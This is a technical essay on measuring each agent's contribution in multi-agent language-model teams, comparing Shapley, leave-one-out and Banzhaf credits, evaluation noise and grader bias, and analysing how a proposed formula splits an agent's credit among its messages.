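Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of noise on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran three open-weight models in two agent set-ups, with ten passes through the tasks for each configuration. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst passes. Turning off random sampling did not remove the variation. Two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then slightly different words, which led to different searches, and only one of the runs fixed the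 bug.

By one calculation, detecting a two-point difference between two systems takes about nine passes per system, at the median noise level and with 80% power. A leave-one-out credit of −0.02 means that the full team scores two points lower than the team without that agent. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, finding the sign of that credit would take 2 × 9 × 500 = 9,000 runs.

Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point, because the developer also wants to know whether the agent is harmful on other tasks. Ten runs on each of 50 tasks contain less information about this than one run on each of 500. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem to see how much repetition helps. The rest of the budget should usually go to new problems. The study also recommends computing confidence intervals by resampling whole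 problems, because treating every run as independent makes them too narrow.

### Noise and bias in the grading

A language model that grades the answers can add random variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, compared this variation with the variation between agent runs. For two models, repeating the runs gave standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 percentage points, while regrading fixed runs gave 0.95 and 0.79. The variation was too small to change which model ranked higher, but a standard deviation of one percentage point is half the size of a credit of −0.02.

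Systematic grading errors are more dangerous because extra runs do not reduce them. If a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every team's answers, the measured differences between teams usually shrink but keep their signs. The signs can change when the mistakes depend on who wrote the answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the language model Mistral Large, when grading biology answers, accepted 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. It also accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from each. If both models were right 70% of the time, it would score them at about 0.87 and 0.72.

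The same could happen to a Reviewer that rewrites correct answers in a style the grader often rejects. Its credit would be negative although it did no harm, and more runs would only make the wrong result look more certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people grade a sample of the same answers, using their grades to estimate the grader's error rates, and correcting the score accordingly. The corrected confidence interval also includes the uncertainty from this sample. For credits, the sample should contain answers from teams with and without the agent, to show whether the grader's error rates differ between them.

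### Leave-one-out credit as a substitute

Leave-one-out credit needs only n + 1 team scores for n agents. In the failed-run example, where the Reviewer blocks a team that would otherwise succeed, the method gives the Reviewer −1 and the other two agents 0. This identifies the harmful agent, but the credits add up to −1 although the team score being divided is 0. The method also gives the Planner and the Database agent no credit for work that would have succeeded without the Reviewer.

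When scores are noisy, leave-one-out saves fewer runs than one would expect from the number of coalitions. One round of leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs, and one random order with fresh runs takes about n. Both give each agent one difference between two noisy scores, and leave-one-out avoids only the variation between coalitions. In the worked case with pass/fail scores, it would still need up to 4,802 rounds to find the sign of a credit of −0.02, compared with up to 5,667 orders for Shapley credit.

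Two studies tested whether leave-one-out credit and Shapley credit agree in practice. *Agent That Matters* examines MetaGPT, a system in which language models play the roles in a software company, on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The Product Manager was a dominant veto player, an agent without which the others achieve little or nothing. The QA Engineer, which tests the code, had a negligible or negative impact. The study concludes that in hierarchical teams, leave-one-out credit is a reliable proxy for Shapley credit and for the Banzhaf value, a related measure.

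Such agreement is easier when there is a veto player, because both methods rank an indispensable agent first. This does not show that they agree about agents whose credit is near zero, such as the QA Engineer.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, looked for bottleneck agents, those whose removal or improvement changes the team's results most. They tested teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents on crafting, office work, web research and programming, with four patterns of communication. They ran the coalitions on 100 tasks per benchmark, three times each, and compared leave-one-out credit with Shapley credit. When the intervention was removing agents, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens. (The saving reached 11.9 times for other interventions, such as replacing an agent's model.)

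Leave-one-out and Shapley credit agreed least on the office benchmark, where their correlation fell to 0.10 in one set-up. Two of the agents there had the same role, so removing either one changed little, and leave-one-out gave both almost no credit. Shapley credit also counted smaller teams in which only one of them was present. Part of the agreement between the two methods depended on essential agents. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley credits with the essential agent always present, the correlation across the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

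Removing an agent had a positive Shapley value, meaning negative credit for the agent, in only 7 of 80 combinations of agent and set-up, and the value never exceeded 0.017. With 300 runs per coalition, the 95% interval for a team of five that succeeds about half the time could be as wide as ±0.026, so some or all of these seven agents may not be harmful. Yet when Lu and colleagues removed the agent that leave-one-out ranked as the best to remove, success on 200 separate tasks stayed the same or improved in 12 of 16 set-ups. Leave-one-out credit is therefore a sensible first test for a developer deciding whether to remove an agent, but it cannot stand in for the sign of a Shapley credit.

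Both studies warn against introspective removal, a shortcut in which language models estimate how the team would have done without an agent and the smaller team is never run. *Agent That Matters* found that it was not a faithful substitute for real removal and that it significantly increased token usage. Lu and colleagues found that it used far fewer resources than real removal, but its estimates on the crafting benchmark were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the smaller team failed. Such errors lower the removed agent's leave-one-out credit, so they can make useful agents look harmful. HiveMind, which uses credits to choose prompts to improve, instead saves runs by assigning a score of zero to teams that its workflow cannot run.

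### A value that tolerates noise

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whereas Shapley credit gives every coalition size the same total weight. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied the Banzhaf value as a way to measure how much each training example helps a model. They retrained an image classifier with five random seeds and computed values for 20 images, five of which had wrong labels. The rankings from different seeds were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley.

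They then defined a safety margin, the largest disturbance to the scores that cannot reverse the order of any two clearly distinguishable examples. Shapley values have a larger margin than leave-one-out. Banzhaf values have the largest margin of all measures that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the outcome. In the failed-run example, the Banzhaf values are 1/4 for the Planner, 1/4 for the Database agent and −1/4 for the Reviewer. They add up to 1/4, although the team scored 0.

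The Banzhaf value could be useful for picking out the weakest agent in a noisy team. But the safety margin applies to the order of the agents' scores, not to whether each score is positive or negative, and a developer who wants to divide the team's score needs Shapley credit.

### When to call a credit negative

A developer should treat a credit as negative only if its whole confidence interval lies below zero. The interval should come from resampling tasks, keeping all of a task's runs together, so that it reflects variation in the random orders, the agents' outputs and the tasks. If the agent with a credit of −0.02 is estimated at exactly that value and there is no run noise, 300 orders give an interval from −0.054 to 0.014, which leaves the sign unresolved. With 2,000 orders, the interval runs from about −0.033 to −0.007, and the developer can call the agent net-harmful.

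The developer should fix the number of tasks and orders in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero produces too many false alarms. Larger teams also need wider intervals. If ten agents all have a true credit of zero and their errors are independent, there is about a 22% chance that at least one 95% interval lies entirely below zero. Using 99.5% intervals reduces this to about 2.5%, but increases the number of orders needed in the worked case from 865 to about 1,773.

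If the sign of an agent's credit is unresolved, the developer has reason to withhold the penalty or test more tasks, but not to conclude that the agent is harmless. Setting the credit to zero would also break credit conservation, so the developer should record the original estimate and its interval.

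## What the sign and size of a negative credit show

Even if a developer has done enough runs to know every credit exactly, a negative credit does not equal the damage an agent does, and removing the agent does not always help.

In the running example, the Reviewer lowers the full team's value by 0.6, but its credit is only −0.3. The other 0.3 comes from lower credits for the Planner and the Database agent, which each fall by 0.15, from 0.5 without the Reviewer to 0.35 with it.

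### How Shapley credit divides a loss

The simple games from the uniqueness proof explain this division. The running example is the sum of four of these games, and in each, the members of one group share an amount equally.

| Group that must be present | Amount | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Database | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planner and Reviewer | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Database and Reviewer | −0.3 | −0.15 |

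The Reviewer can spoil the Planner's work only if the Planner is there, so the loss of 0.3 requires both agents, and each gets half of it. The formula uses only the coalitions' scores, so the split does not depend on which agent made the mistake.

When a loss requires more agents, each agent's share of it is smaller. Suppose success requires all of g agents, and one additional agent, a blocker, makes every team it joins fail. The blocker lowers the score only when it joins last, which happens in 1/(g + 1) of the orders, so its credit is −1/(g + 1). Each needed agent also loses 1/(g + 1) of credit, falling from 1/g to 1/(g(g + 1)).

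| Needed agents | Blocker's Shapley credit | Each needed agent's credit | Blocker's leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.333 | 0.167 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.200 | 0.050 | −1 |
| 9 | −0.100 | 0.011 | −1 |
| 19 | −0.050 | 0.003 | −1 |

In a team of twenty, the blocker gets a credit of −0.05 for turning certain success into certain failure. A developer who investigates only agents with credits below −0.1 would miss it. The blocker still stands out because its credit is negative, while each teammate's is positive and one nineteenth the size.

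Adding agents dilutes the penalty mainly in pipelines, where every step depends on the others. Adding null players leaves it unchanged. If ten agents each add 0.1 to the score independently and the Reviewer destroys 60% of whatever they produce, the Reviewer's credit is still −0.3, because it shares each small loss only with the agent whose work it damaged.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components added to a single language-model agent: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent scored 0.24 with all five components and 0.42 without planning, so planning's leave-one-out credit was −0.18. Its Shapley credit was −0.057, less than a third as large.

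### Duplicate blockers and split identities

Suppose a team needs both a Planner and a Database agent to succeed, and has two Reviewers, either of which blocks success. A Reviewer lowers the score only if it joins after the Planner and the Database agent but before the other Reviewer. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each Reviewer's credit is −1/12. Their total penalty is 1/6, half the penalty a single Reviewer would get.

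With b blockers and g needed agents, the total penalty is the probability that all the needed agents join before the first blocker:

g! × b! / (g + b)!

With two needed agents, the blockers' combined penalty is 1/3 for one blocker, 1/6 for two and 1/10 for three. The penalty shrinks as blockers are added, although the team fails just as completely.

Leave-one-out credit misses duplicate blockers. Removing one Reviewer leaves the other in place, so the score stays at 0 and each gets a credit of 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for helpful agents that each have an identical clone.

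Shapley credit is equal for identical agents, which contradicts a claim by Yang and colleagues that an agent receives almost no credit for duplicating another's work. If success requires a Planner and a Database agent, each receives a credit of 1/2. Adding a second, identical Database agent gives the Planner 2/3 and each Database agent 1/6.

Economists use the term false-name manipulation for a participant entering under several names to increase its share. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data. If success requires all n participants and one of them splits into k parts that are all needed, its total Shapley share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). For example, if one of two participants splits in two, its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

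Splitting a harmful agent can raise or lower its total penalty. If the Reviewer becomes two agents that block success only when both are present, all four agents share the loss equally, so the two Reviewers together get −1/2. If either Reviewer can block success alone, together they get −1/6. Splitting can also raise or lower a positive share. In one voting game in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a player gains a third by splitting into two but loses two thirds by splitting into five.

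*Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality in Cooperative Games and Networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no credit rule can satisfy efficiency, the null-player property and collusion neutrality together. Collusion neutrality means that two players cannot change their combined share by acting as one. The Banzhaf value satisfies the last two properties but not efficiency. It gives the single blocker −1/4 and each of two blockers −1/8, so the total is unchanged.

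Unlike operators of data markets, developers know which of their agents run the same model with the same instructions, so they can treat those agents as one player. Burnat and Davidson similarly group near-identical data. In their simulations, a data provider that submitted duplicates under several names raised its total Shapley payment by 74% without grouping. With grouping, its payment was 4% lower than if it had submitted honestly. Grouping the two Reviewers restores their joint Shapley credit to −1/3 and makes their joint leave-one-out credit −1.

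### Null and nullifying players

A blocker is the opposite extreme from a null player, which changes no team's score. In *Null or Nullifying Players*, van den Brink (2007) calls a player nullifying if every team that includes it scores zero. A blocker's Shapley credit is minus the Shapley-weighted average score of the teams it could join. This credit is close to zero when few of those teams would succeed without the blocker, so blockers in long pipelines get small penalties.

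Van den Brink shows that Shapley credit and equal division, which gives each agent v(N)/n, differ by one axiom. Shapley credit requires null players to get zero. If nullifying players must get zero instead, and the other three axioms stay the same, equal division is the only possible rule. Each agent then gets the shared reward that the Reviewer received at the start, divided by the number of agents.

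Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding whether zero credit should go to an idle agent, which does nothing, or to a nullifying agent, which reduces the score of any team it joins to zero. A developer who accepts the other three axioms and gives the idle agent zero must give the nullifying agent negative credit, unless every team it could join already scores zero.

*Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) derives equal division without assuming additivity. It uses a condition equivalent to requiring that an agent's credit stay the same when a task is added on which that agent ruins every team. Equal division meets this condition because the full team earns nothing on the new task. Shapley credit does not, because it also counts the smaller teams that would have succeeded on that task without the agent.

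An agent can also do harm by preventing cooperation while leaving individual work intact. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, call such a player dummifying. Any team it joins scores only the sum of what its members would score alone. Suppose the Planner and the Database agent score 0.2 each alone and 1.0 together, but only 0.4 when a Reviewer that scores 0 alone keeps interrupting them. The Reviewer's Shapley credit is

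1/3 × (0.4 − 1.0) = −0.2

The Reviewer gets 0 under equal surplus division, which gives each agent its solo score and splits the remainder equally. Shapley credit therefore penalizes lost cooperation as well as spoiled work.

### When the sign gives the wrong answer about removal

Yang and colleagues' claim that a negative Shapley value means "the system performs better without that player" is true in the running example but not in general. The table shows three teams that each score 0.8 with all their agents present. In each team, the Planner and the Database agent are interchangeable, so the second and fifth columns apply to either.

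| Team | Planner or Database alone | Reviewer alone | Planner and Database | Reviewer with one of them | All three | Reviewer's credit | Score change if the Reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.067 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.067 | +0.1 |

In team A, the Reviewer's credit is negative, but removing it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. A Reviewer that compares two drafts could behave like this. With both drafts, it finds mistakes that neither author noticed. With only one draft, it has nothing to compare and invents objections. Its credit is

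(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × −0.4) + (1/6 × −0.4) + (1/3 × 0.2) = −0.067

The harm in the two smaller teams outweighs the benefit in the full team, although a developer who always runs all three agents would never see that harm.

In team B, as with the earlier Reviewer that scored 1.0 alone, the credit is positive although the full team would do better without the agent. This Reviewer can answer questions alone and improves the work of either agent by itself. When both are present, the draft is already good and the edits make it slightly worse. The credit is

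(1/3 × 0.6) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/3 × −0.1) = 0.2

Most of it comes from the 0.6 that the Reviewer scores alone, which does not help a team that already has better agents.

Teams A and C have the same full score and the same credits: 0.433 each for the Planner and the Database agent, and −0.067 for the Reviewer. But removing the Reviewer hurts team A and helps team C. A developer who records only the credits and the full score cannot tell the two teams apart.

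Memory in *More Is Not Always Better* resembles team B's Reviewer. On the mathematics problems, it had a Shapley credit of +0.015. Adding it to tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.33 to 0.38, but adding it to the best combination (tool use, reasoning and reflection) lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.42. That drop is one problem in 100 and could be due to chance, but a positive credit did not guarantee that memory belonged in the best set.

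*Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026) describes negative credit more accurately, as a sign that a player reduces the outcome "on average". Its method for forming groups still splits off every player with a negative credit. It then recalculates the remaining players' credits, because new negative ones can appear, and merges groups that would score more together. In team A, the method would repeatedly split off the Reviewer for its negative credit and merge it back because the combined score of 0.8 is higher than the separate scores of 0.6 + 0.

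### Changing teams and fixed teams

Averaging over coalitions makes sense when the developer does not know which agents will be present. A system may choose agents separately for each task, or agents may time out. Suppose that in team A the Planner and the Database agent are each available with probability q, independently. Adding the Reviewer then changes the expected score by

2q(1 − q) × (−0.4) + q² × 0.2

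The first term covers the cases with one of the two agents present, and the second covers the cases with both.

| Availability of each agent | Expected effect of adding the Reviewer |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.15 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | +0.14 |
| 100% | +0.20 |

The Shapley credit, −0.067, is the average of this effect over all q from 0 to 1, weighted equally. It therefore suits a developer who knows nothing about how often the agents are available. A developer who knows that they respond 95% of the time should use the effect at q = 0.95 instead, and would keep the Reviewer.

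For a fixed team, the relevant comparison is with the team that would replace it. *Compositional RL* (2026), which trains language models to work together, uses leave-one-out credit and interprets a negative value as harm to "that particular collaboration". This interpretation is correct and gives the right answer for teams A, B and C. With duplicate blockers, however, the developer must also test removing both at once.

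The sign also depends on whether the developer removes an agent or replaces its model. Lu and colleagues rarely found negative credit when they removed agents. When they replaced an agent's model, the average effect across coalitions was positive in 46% of cases, though usually small. A positive credit under removal therefore shows that keeping the agent is better than removing it, but a different model might still do its job better.

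### Evidence from data valuation

Researchers have tested removing negatively valued items most thoroughly in data valuation, where the players are training examples and a coalition's score is the accuracy of a model trained on its examples. Early results were encouraging. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, deleted examples with negative Shapley values, weighted the rest according to their values, and retrained the model.

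| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Detecting gender from faces | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Tagging veterinary notes | 87.5% | 90.1% |

These gains came from deletion and reweighting together, so they do not show how much deletion achieved alone. In a separate experiment on predicting cancer, removing the patients with the lowest values also improved the model.

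These tasks favored the method. The lesion images came from a web search, so Ghorbani and Zou expected many to be mislabeled or irrelevant, and experts had produced the test images. But an example can have a negative value without being faulty. In the gender experiment, every image with a negative value showed a man, and men were over-represented in the training data. The same images might have been useful in a collection with fewer men.

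Later work found these results do not generalize. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that Shapley values alone cannot reliably show which of two sets of examples is better. For any list of values and any two sets, they construct two scoring functions that produce the same values but rank the sets differently. Without further assumptions about the scores, no test based only on the values can guarantee better results than guessing. Teams A and C are a small example of this.

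Wang and colleagues extend the result to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit. The result must have an exception for leave-one-out, though, because that method compares the full set with the set without one particular item.

In the experiments with clean data, models trained on the examples with the highest Shapley values were only slightly better than models trained on random selections, and sometimes worse. The method did much better when many examples were deliberately mislabeled, and came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random selections.

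A mislabeled example is usually worse than a correct one, whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley values select the best set of a given size if replacing any bad item with any good one never lowers the score. This does not show that a smaller set would be better, since even the worst item may help a little.

The sign is reliable under a different condition, which is that an item never raises some coalitions' scores while lowering others'. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, call such an item a consistent player. If a consistent player lowers any coalition's score, its credit is negative and removing it cannot lower the score. They found that training examples rarely violate this condition when the score is whether the model gets one particular test question right. The condition can fail when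 the score covers many questions, because an example that helps with some may hurt performance on others.

The NASH method computes Shapley values for each test question separately. It selects examples that help with questions the current selection does not yet cover, instead of adding up all the values. In experiments, NASH outperformed selection by ordinary Shapley values with both clean and mislabeled data.

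### From training data to agents

The same separation can explain the misleading sign in team A. Suppose its scores are success rates over four kinds of task.

| Share of tasks | Teams that succeed | Reviewer's credit | Change in success if the Reviewer leaves the full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All except the Reviewer alone or with only one other agent | −1/3 | 0 |
| 20% | Only the full team | +1/3 | −1 |
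| 20% | All with the Planner or the Database agent | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | None | 0 | 0 |

These tasks reproduce team A's scores exactly, and the Reviewer is consistent on each of them. On the first kind of task, it does harm only in smaller teams. On the second, the full team needs it. The average credit is negative because the first kind is twice as common, but no task gives a reason to remove the Reviewer from the full team. Developers should therefore examine credits by task type before averaging them.

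A broken agent, like a mislabeled example, probably does harm whatever else is present. A Database agent that always returns corrupted tables is likely to harm any team that uses them, so the sign of its credit should be informative. Agents with specialized roles are less likely to have a consistent effect, because their usefulness depends on which other agents are present. A Reviewer is useful only when there is something to review, and a second Database agent may help only if the first one fails.

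Agent teams are also usually much smaller than training sets. Nobody can train a model on every subset of thousands of examples, so data valuation has to rely on summaries such as Shapley values. A developer with three to five agents can score every coalition and see directly whether an agent helps some coalitions and harms others, and how the team performs without it.

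## Passing a harmful agent's credit to its messages

A credit of −0.3 means that the Reviewer tends to lower the team's score, but it doesn't show which of its messages caused the harm, and some may have been useful. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each agent's credit among its messages so that training can treat them differently. They do this only for runs that score above zero, and use the first-error search for the rest.

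### The message reward formula

The method has three steps:

1. Compute the agent's Shapley credit, φ.
2. Have a judge, such as a language model, label each of the agent's k messages. The label s is +1 if the message follows the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against that direction, and 0 if it does neither.
3. Give each message the reward

r = φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)]

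Here s̄ is the mean of the agent's k labels, and λ, which can be at most 1/2, sets how much the labels matter. If λ is 0, every message gets an equal share, φ/k. The paper's current version, from July 2026, uses this formula in place of a different one in the November 2025 version.

The message rewards always add up to the agent's credit:

Σ r = φ × [k × 1/k + λ(Σs − k × s̄)] = φ × [1 + λ × 0] = φ

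The second term is zero because k × s̄ equals the sum of the labels. This holds even if the labels are wrong, so checking the sum cannot catch a labeling error, just as it could not catch a wrong sign in the sampled credits.

The limit on λ prevents any message's reward from exceeding the agent's whole credit in magnitude. The most extreme case is one message labeled +1 when all the others are labeled −1. The mean label is then −1 + 2/k, so the first message's share of the credit is 1/k + 2λ(1 − 1/k), which reaches 1 when λ is 1/2. With scores between 0 and 1 and this limit on λ, rewards always stay between −1 and 1, so clipping them to that range, which Yang and colleagues suggest as a safeguard, has no effect.

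### Why the signs reverse

Suppose the Reviewer sends three messages. The first replaces a correct sales figure with a wrong one, the second rewrites the summary around the wrong figure, and the third warns that the new figure does not match the query result. The Reviewer's overall contribution is harmful, so the two edits follow its direction and the warning works against it. The labels are +1, +1 and −1, with a mean of 1/3. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are

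First edit: −0.3 × [1/3 + 0.5 × (1 − 1/3)] = −0.3 × 2/3 = −0.2

Second edit: the same, −0.2

Warning: −0.3 × [1/3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1/3)] = −0.3 × (−1/3) = +0.1

They add up to −0.3. For an agent with a credit of +0.3, the same labels would give +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1. Messages that continue what an agent is doing therefore receive the largest rewards if the agent is helpful and the largest penalties if it is net-harmful. A net-harmful agent can also receive a positive reward for a message that works against its own harm.

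This reversal is useful because an equal split would give the warning a credit of −0.1, the same as the edit that made it necessary. According to *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyze satellite and aerial images, an agent learns not to correct its errors if a run's negative advantage also applies to the turns that fixed an error.

### When corrections earn nothing

A message labeled −1 earns a positive reward for a net-harmful agent only if its share of the credit is negative, which requires

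λ(1 + s̄) > 1/k

If we multiply both sides by k and set λ = 1/2, the condition becomes that the sum of (1 + s) over all the agent's messages is greater than 2. Each harmful message adds 2 to this sum, each neutral message adds 1, and each correction adds 0. An agent that makes one harmful edit and otherwise only corrects it therefore gets no reward for the corrections. If an agent sends only two messages and one is a correction, the sum is at most 2, so the correction can't earn a positive reward.

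The table shows the rewards for different sets of labels when the credit is −0.3 and λ is 0.5.

| Labels | Each harmful message (+1) | Each neutral message (0) | Each correction (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.30 | | |
| +1, −1 | −0.30 | | 0 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −0.30 | | 0 |
| +1, 0, −1 | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.20 | | +0.10 |
| +1, 0, 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | |
| +1, +1, +1 | −0.10 | | |
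| −1, −1, −1 | | | −0.10 |

Identical labels cancel out, so the last two rows give the same rewards. Three corrections lose as much as three harmful edits.

If an agent sends only one message, that message receives all of the agent's credit, whatever the message's label. This is common for a Reviewer that speaks once at the end. If its message contains ten good edits and one that spoils the answer, the formula cannot separate them. A developer would need units smaller than messages. The teams in He et al. have such units, and a wrong claim penalizes only the agent that made it.

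### Neutral and extra messages

Under the current formula, a neutral message gets φ(1/k − λs̄), which is usually not close to zero, although Yang and colleagues write that redundant and neutral messages get rewards near zero. At λ = 1/2, a net-harmful agent loses credit on its neutral messages unless its harmful messages outnumber its corrections by at least two.

A helpful agent usually gets some positive credit for neutral messages. If the Planner has a credit of 0.35 and sends one useful plan and two empty acknowledgments, the plan gets 0.233 and each acknowledgment gets 0.058. This weakens the paper's argument that low rewards for redundant messages discourage agents from dominating the conversation to collect credit.

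Extra messages also reduce the penalty on each harmful one. If a Reviewer's only message is a harmful edit, that edit receives −0.3. If the Reviewer adds nine neutral messages, the edit receives −0.165 and each neutral message receives −0.015. If it instead spreads the harm over ten messages, all labeled +1, each receives only −0.03. The total is −0.3 in every case, so whether the smaller penalties matter depends on how the optimizer combines messages.

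With mixed labels, extra messages have the opposite effect. Suppose five of the Reviewer's ten messages are harmful and five are corrections. Each harmful message gets −0.18 and each correction gets +0.12. The penalties total −0.9 and the rewards +0.6, which still add up to −0.3, but the training signal has a total size of 1.5, five times that of the credit. This happens because adding messages shrinks each message's equal share of the credit but not the adjustment for its label. A developer could avoid the larger signal by making λ smaller for agents with more messages. For example, setting λ to 1.5/k leaves the three-message example unchanged and, with ten messages, gives −0.075 to each harmful message and +0.015 to each correction.

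### Harm outside the recorded run

The formula divides the credit among the messages in the recorded run, but the credit also depends on runs of smaller teams, in which the agent may have sent different messages. In team A from the previous section, the Reviewer helped the full team, but its credit was −0.067 because it did harm in smaller teams.

If the Reviewer sent three messages in the full team's run and all of them helped, a judge following the definition would label them all −1, since they work against its harmful overall direction, and each would get −0.022. Better labels cannot solve this problem. Credit conservation requires the rewards to add up to −0.067, and the harmful messages are not in the recorded run, so the helpful ones receive the whole penalty.

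### What the label means

The paper's method section defines a label of +1 by the direction of the agent's actual contribution, but its discussion says that to assign the label, the judge only needs to decide whether a message is "aligned with the agent's intended role".

The two descriptions usually agree for a helpful agent but can lead to opposite labels for a net-harmful one. The Reviewer is meant to catch mistakes, so a judge using the second description would label the warning +1 and the two harmful edits −1, giving a mean label of −1/3.

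| Message | Label by actual direction | Reward | Label by intended role | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the correct figure | +1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Rewrites the summary around the wrong figure | +1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Warns that the figure does not match | −1 | +0.1 | +1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | −0.3 | | −0.3 |

With labels based on the intended role, the two harmful edits cost nothing and the warning takes the whole penalty.

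The result is even worse if the Reviewer makes two good edits and one that spoils the answer. A judge that labels good work +1 labels these edits +1, +1 and −1. The good edits then get −0.2 each, while the harmful one gets +0.1. Under the method section's definition, the good edits would get 0 and the harmful one −0.3.

An agent's contribution can also differ from its intended role when the agent does nothing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding the causes of failed runs. If one agent makes up a fact and a verifier that should have caught it does not, the benchmark attributes the failure to the verifier. By that standard, a Reviewer that approves every draft unchanged fails at its role whenever a draft is wrong. But the Reviewer is a null player, so its Shapley credit is zero and there is no penalty to divide among its messages.

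### Do labeling errors matter?

Yang and colleagues reply to concerns about unreliable judges that occasional mistakes only move an agent's own credit between its messages. They are right about the totals, since both columns of rewards in the table add up to −0.3 and the other agents' rewards do not change. But this step exists only to separate an agent's good messages from its bad ones, and a labeling error can defeat that purpose even when the total is right.

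Random errors do limited damage. If a judge labels each of the Reviewer's three messages correctly 80% of the time and gives the opposite label otherwise, the expected reward for each of the two edits is −0.16 instead of −0.2, and the expected reward for the warning is +0.02 instead of +0.1. The warning still earns more than the edits, although its expected reward falls to zero at 75% accuracy. A judge that applies the wrong definition of the label makes the same mistake in every run, so its errors do not average out.

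Accuracy of around 80% is close to the best result in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on a related task. People labeled 8,509 steps by single agents as +1 for progress, 0 for neutral or exploratory steps, and −1 for errors. Two people labeling the same steps agreed 89.1% of the time. The best of 20 language models matched the final human labels on 81.6% of steps. The models gave +1 too often and had particular trouble with neutral steps.

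These labels had a fixed meaning. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the judge has a harder task because the correct label for each message depends on whether the agent helped or harmed overall. A model that tends to label good-looking steps +1 would also tend to give +1 to a harmful agent's best messages, and that mistake would penalize them.

Finding the message behind a failure is harder than finding the agent responsible. With full records of the runs, the judges tested by Chen and colleagues named the right agent in 65.9% of failures but the decisive step in only 30.3%. Human experts also agreed less about steps (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about agents (0.72). Hiding the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered the judges' accuracy on steps to 17%, so a judge should see both what each agent saw and what it wrote.

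Newer models have the same difficulty. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) organize a run's record by how information passed between agents before giving it to a model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method identified the responsible agent in about 70% of failed runs and the exact step in 46%. In much longer runs, averaging 156 steps, it found the exact step in at most 24% with the two other models they tested. Choosing one decisive step from a whole run differs from labeling every message, but these results suggest that judges make more than occasional mistakes at this level of detail.

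### Separating the label from the sign

A developer can avoid the confusion about labels by asking the judge a question that does not depend on the agent's credit: did this message help the task (+1), hurt it (−1) or do neither (0)? If h is the answer, multiplying it by the sign of φ gives the label that the formula needs. The formula then becomes

r = φ/k + λ|φ|(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the mean answer. In the example, the edits have h = −1 and the warning has h = +1, so the rewards are again −0.2, −0.2 and +0.1. A helpful message now always gets more than a harmful one from the same agent, whether the agent's credit is positive or negative.

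This version also limits the damage when the credit has the wrong sign. In the original formula, every reward is a multiple of φ, so if an estimate gives the Reviewer +0.3 instead of −0.3 and the labels stay the same, every reward changes sign. The harmful edits get +0.2 each and the warning gets −0.1. With the fixed question, the edits get 0 and the warning gets +0.3. The total is still wrong, but the warning keeps the highest reward.

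Estimates are most likely to have the wrong sign when the true credit is close to zero, so the reversed rewards are usually small. But Yang and colleagues also suggest rescaling the rewards in each run so that the largest falls in a target range. Rescaling could turn an uncertain credit of 0.02 into a large reward with the wrong sign.

### Message labels without an agent total

Other methods score steps or messages without dividing up an agent's credit. This avoids the sign reversal, but the rewards are no longer guaranteed to add up to the agent's contribution.

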